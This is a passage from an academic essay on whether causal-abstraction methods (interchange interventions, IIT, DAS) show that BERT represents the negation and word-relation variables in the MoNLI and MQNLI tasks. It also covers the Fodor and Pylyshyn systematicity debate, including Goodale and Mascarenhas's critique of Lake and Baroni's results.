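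The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Sutter and colleagues think that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information, and that researchers should choose this assumption case by case. Geiger and colleagues keep the broad definition and expect the restrictions to come from the explanation's purpose. Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the maps.

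Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. Geiger and colleagues say that even multilayered reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map did very well with the other algorithms. We therefore can't count on bad matches being too hard to find.

### How far the theorem reaches the NLI results

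The theorem does not apply to the whole-vector swaps on MoNLI and MQNLI, because these swaps use no map that could contain the answers. The researchers still had some freedom, since they chose the best location and then looked for subsets of examples in which every swap worked. But they had far fewer choices than if they could have used any one-to-one function. The matches they found were also far from complete, which would be surprising if the method could fit anything.

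IIT is similarly safe because the researchers fix the location before training and swap the whole vector there. However, IIT changes the network's weights until the swaps succeed, so a large network could in principle memorize the right outcome for each training swap, much as φ⁻¹ does in the proof. High accuracy on swaps between new examples is therefore important evidence that BERT learned something general.

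DAS is the method most exposed to this problem. The proof requires maps far more flexible than a rotation, so it doesn't apply to the MoNLI result. But even the linear maps of Sutter and colleagues sometimes scored higher on the name task than the language model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

Researchers could check the MoNLI result with a test like the experiment with different names, using the dataset's own split. They would fit the rotation on the training sentences and measure accuracy on the test sentences, whose replaced words are different. If accuracy fell sharply, the rotation would probably be specific to the training words. If it stayed high, there would be much stronger evidence that BERT has a general variable for the word relation.

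### Two algorithms that pass the same swaps

Even with a fixed location and no map, a match with one causal model doesn't exclude others. Consider sentences with up to two negations, such as "It is false that the girl is not dancing". Two algorithms label them equally well:

- *Step by step*: find the relation between the two words, reverse it if there is an inner "not", and reverse the result if the sentence begins with "It is false that".
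- *Counting*: find the relation between the two words, count the negations, and reverse the relation once if the number is odd.

Both start with the word relation, and changing it has the same effect in both. A network that follows either algorithm will therefore pass every swap of the word relation, and a million such swaps would bring us no closer to knowing which one it uses. Swaps of the later variables can separate them. Take these two examples:

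| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | It is false that the girl is not dancing. | It is false that the girl is not moving. | entailment |
| Source | It is false that the boy is moving. | It is false that the boy is running. | entailment |

The algorithms predict the following labels for the base after a swap:

| Variable taken from the source | Step by step | Counting |
|---|---|---|
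| Relation between the words | neutral | neutral |
| Relation after the inner "not" | entailment | (no such variable) |
| Whether the number of negations is odd | (no such variable) | neutral |

To find out which algorithm a network follows, researchers would test for a location that behaves like the variable in the second row and for one that behaves like the variable in the third. They would also need to swap the word relation alone within any location that passes the second test, because a location that holds the word relation and the inner "not" side by side would pass without combining them. The search for single words inside BERT's apparent entailment variable revealed the same kind of problem.

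Counting negative words is a realistic alternative explanation, because in MQNLI whether their number is odd or even is enough to tell contradictions from entailments. INFER and the causal model used for IIT on MQNLI each have only one intermediate variable, so each is compatible with many fuller accounts of what happens before and after it. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that several algorithms can match one network and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network.

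A network's mistakes can also give rise to a rival causal model. Suppose a network follows the negation rule for every word pair except one. A causal model that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, while the plain rule matches it only approximately. Strictly, the network implements the rule with the exception. Geiger and colleagues argue that the plain rule may still be the better explanation. It is simpler, so it may predict new cases better, and it lets us call the network's answer for the excepted pair a mistake.

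This defense is reasonable for a network with a few exceptions to the rule. It is weaker for BERT on MoNLI, where the search confirmed the rule for only about 9% of the examples. In that case, the plain rule is justified only if it predicts what BERT does with the rest.

### Does systematicity have to come from the architecture?

Even if further swaps showed that a network finds the word relation, reverses it for each negation and handles every new combination, Fodor and Pylyshyn would not be satisfied. They wanted a theory of the mind to explain why systematicity exists at all, and Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that neural networks still don't provide that explanation.

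In a symbolic system, the same parts and the same rule produce both "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Excluding the second sentence would take an extra rule, such as one that allows only Ann in the first place, which would complicate the system and need an explanation. A neural network can understand one sentence and not the other without an extra rule, depending on its weights. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that symbolic systems are systematic by default and that ordinary networks are not.

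Their main target is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who claimed to have met the challenge by training a standard Transformer on many small artificial languages. Each language has words for colored discs and words for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. The network sees some examples from a new language and has to interpret a new string. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic:

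- On 100 randomly generated strings, the network was right for every assignment of words to colors on 51 strings, and wrong for every assignment on 25.
- Its accuracy on one type of string was 62% when the color it had to generalize to was green and 16% when it was yellow.
- It had trained on operations that produce two to eight discs. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or to give it back just once.

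These failures come from one small network trained for a single task, so they are weak evidence about what larger models can do. The main argument would hold even if the network had behaved perfectly, because that would only show that a network *can* implement a symbolic system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied.

The best reply is that a mechanism can explain systematic behavior whether a network was built with it or learned it. If BERT's weights carry out the negation rule, the rule explains why BERT can apply "not" to a word pair it has seen only without "not". Some evidence suggests that networks can learn such mechanisms unaided. DAS found the natural algorithm for the equality task in a small network that had learned by standard training and, as Geiger and colleagues note, could handle objects it had never seen.

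We still have to explain why systematic minds are the rule and not a lucky outcome. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and networks both tend to learn compact solutions, and that a network can switch from memorizing answers to using a general method during training. On this view, gaps are rare because a general rule is simpler than a long list of memorized answers. The symbolic explanation also relies on simplicity, since a grammar with an arbitrary exception is possible but more complicated.

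Which solution is simplest depends on the training data. For BERT trained on SNLI, ignoring "not" was apparently good enough. A preference for simple solutions therefore explains systematicity only when the simplest solution for the training data is systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation that didn't depend on the data. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents in the 1980s, accepted that requirement. He proposed networks that combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence, so that the structure is built in. Goodale and Mascarenhas see this as a serious answer, but one that relies on constraints that standard networks lack.

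A BERT trained with IIT has no such constraints in its architecture. After standard training on whole sentences, the same architecture did badly on MQNLI's hardest split, so the architecture permits the structure but does not require it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would regard the BERT trained with IIT as another network that implements a symbolic system, and they would begin explaining its success with the algorithm the researchers supplied.

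A person who follows a rule because a teacher drilled it into her is still following the rule, and the same could be true of BERT after IIT. But IIT can't show that networks learn such rules without being given them. The BERT that learned MoNLI without IIT provides better evidence on that question, even though its match with the causal model is much less complete.

According to Vegner and colleagues, a network that behaves systematically *without* systematic representations would fully overcome the challenge. The BERT trained with data augmentation looks like a candidate, because its labels on MQNLI were perfect and most of the swaps failed, but it would be hard to show that the structure is missing from the whole network. A failed search with rotations wouldn't be enough, because the network might store the relation nonlinearly. A search with unrestricted maps would find a match whether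 or not the network used the structure.
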